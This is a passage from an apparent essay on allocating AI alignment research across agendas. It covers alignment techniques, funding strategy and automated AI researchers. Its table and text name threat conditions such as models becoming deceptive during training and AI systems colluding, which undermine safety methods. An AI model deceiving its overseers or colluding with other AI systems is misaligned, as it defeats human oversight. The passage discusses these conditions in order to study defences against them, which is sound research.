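They examined seven alignment techniques and asked which of seven conditions might cause each to fail. Besides human feedback and debate, the techniques include AI feedback, in which a model rates answers according to written principles, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Representation engineering, their example of interpretability, finds the patterns of activations that accompany a concept such as honesty and changes them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that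 would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. The table in this report omits the seventh technique, iterated amplification, because the paper's text and table disagree about it.

| Condition | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept high costs for safety | Holds up | Unclear | Holds up | May fail |
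| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves suddenly | May fail | May fail | Holds up | Unclear |
| Models become deceptive early in training | May fail | Holds up | May fail | Holds up |
| AI systems collude | May fail, except human feedback | May fail | Holds up | Unclear |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave widely | May fail | May fail | Holds up | Holds up |
| Judging work is no easier than doing it | May fail | May fail | Holds up | Holds up |
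| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds up |

The three methods in the second column share five weaknesses, so a developer who uses all three gets less protection than three methods with separate weaknesses would give. Debate and representation engineering clearly share only one. Dung and Mai conclude that interpretability is an important part of a set of safeguards, and that debate deserves much more research because it might protect against early deception, to which interpretability is vulnerable.

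These ratings come mostly from reasoning, not experiments, and they don't show how likely each condition is. Some also look optimistic. Dung and Mai expect representation engineering to keep working however capable models become, but developers have to recheck internal methods on each new model. Dung and Mai also left out evaluations and monitoring, where interpretability has had many of its practical uses.

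Agendas within interpretability can fail together too. Dung and Mai point out that representation engineering might fail if the behaviour that matters for safety has no stable representation inside the model. Many probes and sparse autoencoders would have the same problem. Moving researchers from one of these methods to another therefore diversifies the field less than moving them to debate or control.

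### When agendas need each other

The argument so far assumes that one successful agenda is enough. But agendas sometimes depend on each other, as when auditors need model organisms or AI control requires a probe that takes little compute.

Suppose ten researchers can work on two agendas, and each adds 6 percentage points to her agenda's chance of success. If success on either agenda is enough, putting all ten on one gives a 60% chance, compared with 51% for an even split. If both agendas must succeed, an even split gives a 9% chance, a nine-to-one split gives 3%, and putting all ten on one gives no chance. The argument for balance is therefore strongest when agendas depend on each other. If interpretability depends on other agendas, a funder who wants it to succeed may do best to fund those.

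Some agendas are hard to combine. According to Dung and Mai, interpretability and the three feedback methods fit the way companies train models now, but debate and Scientist AI might require large changes. Those two would be more useful as reserves in case current methods stop working than as extra safeguards today.

### The case for concentration

Agendas may differ greatly in quality. In the earlier example, concentrating effort on one agenda raised its chance of success from 30% to 40%. For a split to do better, the second agenda needs more than about a 14% chance of success, even if it is fully independent of the first (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.14 ≈ 0.40). Many small agendas may fall short of that, and a funder who supports all of them equally could spend most of the money on weak ideas. Splitting people up can also leave every team too small to make progress.

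Researchers aren't interchangeable either. Wu and O'Connor (2022) observe in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that switching is easy in some fields, such as computer modelling of societies, and hard in others, such as brain imaging, where people need special equipment or long retraining. Someone who trains probes could probably move to AI control with little retraining, but moving to agent foundations would require different mathematics and perhaps different tastes. A small group of willing specialists may achieve more than a larger group who switched reluctantly.

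Wu and O'Connor also warn that outsiders can exploit a lack of agreement. Tobacco companies paid for research on asbestos to cast doubt on smoking as a main cause of lung disease. A developer that wanted to release a risky model could similarly choose whichever safety method gave the most favourable result.

However, a community that mixes research strategies can do reasonably well at several goals at once. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin et al., 2018) simulated scientists searching for the statistical model that had generated their data. Some made small changes to the accepted model, some ignored it and proposed others at random, some added complications to it, and some repeated the previous experiment. Those who ignored the accepted model sped up discovery, but a mixed community did best across several goals, including finding the true model early and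 keeping it. The simulations ran for 11,000 experiments, though, and alignment researchers may have time for far fewer.

### What short deadlines change

Exploring gives up some benefit now for a chance of more later, so it is less worthwhile when little time remains. Suppose a team's current method produces one unit of benefit a year. The team could instead spend a year trying an alternative that has a 20% chance of producing three units a year and otherwise produces nothing. After that year, it would use whichever method is better.

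Trying the alternative gives an expected 0.6 units in the first year (0.2 × 3) and 1.4 in each later year (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1).

| Years left | Keep the current method | Try the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 13.2 |

Exploring is worthwhile only if the team has more than two years. Alignment researchers may not have that long. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists mid-2027 as the date by which one leading company's management expected to fully automate AI research.

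But nobody knows the deadline. If one year and ten years are equally likely, trying the alternative gives 6.9 units on average and staying gives 5.5. Staying is better only if a unit of benefit in the one-year case is worth more than eight times as much as in the ten-year case. Some people think it is worth that much, because they expect that early help could prevent an irreversible catastrophe. A community can also have some members prepare for a short deadline and others for a long one.

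A short deadline favours methods that will be usable soon, and these come from several agendas. Within interpretability, it favours probes and monitors over a complete account of how a model works. Among other agendas, it favours control and dangerous-capability evaluations over agent foundations. Most respondents to a survey by Berg and two colleagues expected human-level AI to take more than five years, so the three recommended funding some faster agendas in case it came sooner.

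### Will AI researchers widen the search?

AI systems are beginning to do alignment research themselves, which could greatly reduce the resources needed for exploration. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weak model's supervision. A method's score was the share of the performance gap it closed between the weak teacher (0) and the strong model trained on correct answers (1).

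Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

But the agents needed help to stay varied. When the researchers gave them no starting directions, the agents soon settled on a few ideas, such as having the strong model learn from its own answers. When each agent was given a different direction, the team kept exploring a wider range of ideas, improved faster and finished with a higher score. The experiment compared only one team of nine agents in each setting, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

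The agents' behaviour resembles premature agreement in the bandit models. The agents were copies of one model, so they started with the same beliefs, and they shared their findings on a forum. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect this problem to be general. They argue that research by AI agents may be more correlated than research by people because the agents share weights, training data and training methods. Many such agents could make the same mistake, and their agreement would look like strong evidence.

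Human ideas may not explain why the directed team stayed ahead. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the automated researchers' best methods could beat ideas from 28 people with experience of the relevant problems, and starting the automated researchers from human ideas didn't help. The people were at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt each, but the two results together suggest that keeping agents apart may matter more than giving them ideas.

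AI agents that do research could also pull the field towards problems where progress is easy to score. The same study covers ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, so its results may not carry over to open-ended research. High scores can also mislead. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best methods on a commercial-scale model, the improvement was no larger than the noise. If companies assign agents whatever is easy to measure, work such as finding a planted objective or beating a probe will grow quickly, while theory and ambitious interpretability may not.

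Research on other sciences supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Two reviews, *Bridging Distant Ideas* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), cite a study by Hao and colleagues (2026) of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. The study found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI adoption reduced the range of topics by 4.63%. According to the second review, it also reduced engagement between scientists by 22% as research moved towards areas with plenty of data. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), which covers 46 fields from 1960 to 2024, found that AI-based papers were concentrated in fewer topics than other papers.

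Most of those papers studied AI as a tool for people and appeared before agents could run whole projects, so they are weak evidence of what agents will do. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI encourages small extensions of existing knowledge, and only highly capable AI encourages more novel work.

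People may therefore have to choose the variety deliberately. That would be cheap at the prices Wen and colleagues paid, since ten such projects on ten neglected problems would cost $180,000. But choosing the problems would not be easy. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research among the tasks hardest to supervise, because human judgement about which directions are worthwhile is systematically flawed. They expect human researchers to become more like a funding body as agents take over the experiments.

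### What can funders do?

Existing funders already face this problem, and they have several tools.

**Seed grants** let a funder try many agendas before backing a few. Wu and O'Connor suggest giving most of the money to the most promising approaches and smaller grants to the rest. A small grant is wasted on an agenda that needs a full team. Where switching between approaches is difficult, Wu and O'Connor recommend long-term grants to protect the few laboratories that keep an unpopular approach going.

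**Calls for proposals on neglected topics** let researchers know that money is available before they choose a subject. O'Brien and colleagues recommend spending up to $10 million on independent evaluations of dangerous capabilities, tools for scalable oversight and test environments for multi-agent safety. Open Philanthropy's $40 million call covered 21 areas, or about $1.9 million per area if divided equally. A broad call may still produce a narrow set of grants if most of the good applicants work in the same few areas.

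**Prizes** can make an unpopular agenda more attractive without requiring the funder to pick a team. In Kitcher's example of 100 credit-seekers, doubling the prize for the weaker method would change the split from 72/28 to 50/50, but this would hardly raise the overall chance of success because the original split was already close to the best one. Prizes also require a clear test of success and pay out afterwards, so they suit people who already have a salary and are working on a measurable problem.

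Funders can plan reviews with a set date and standard for deciding whether to keep supporting an agenda. These reviews can stop them from continuing out of habit. But if early results are noisy, a strict review will end some good agendas after an unlucky start, so a new agenda may need a longer trial than an established one.

Funders also need to know what other funders are doing. Wu and O'Connor suggest that if one funder puts all its money into a single topic, the others should branch out. Coordination should be easier in alignment than in many fields because one philanthropic funder is much larger than the rest. But that funder can't direct the companies that pay for their own interpretability teams.

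Most of this advice comes from models and general reasoning. No one appears to have published a test of whether any of these tools improves the results of alignment research. MATS deliberately reduced interpretability's share of its places, but it is unknown whether the scholars it steered elsewhere achieved more than they would have in interpretability.

A lottery among borderline proposals could provide better evidence as well as variety. The winners and losers would differ only by chance, so a funder could compare what the two groups did over the next few years. With 20 winners and 20 losers, the comparison would detect only large differences, so several funders might have to pool their results.
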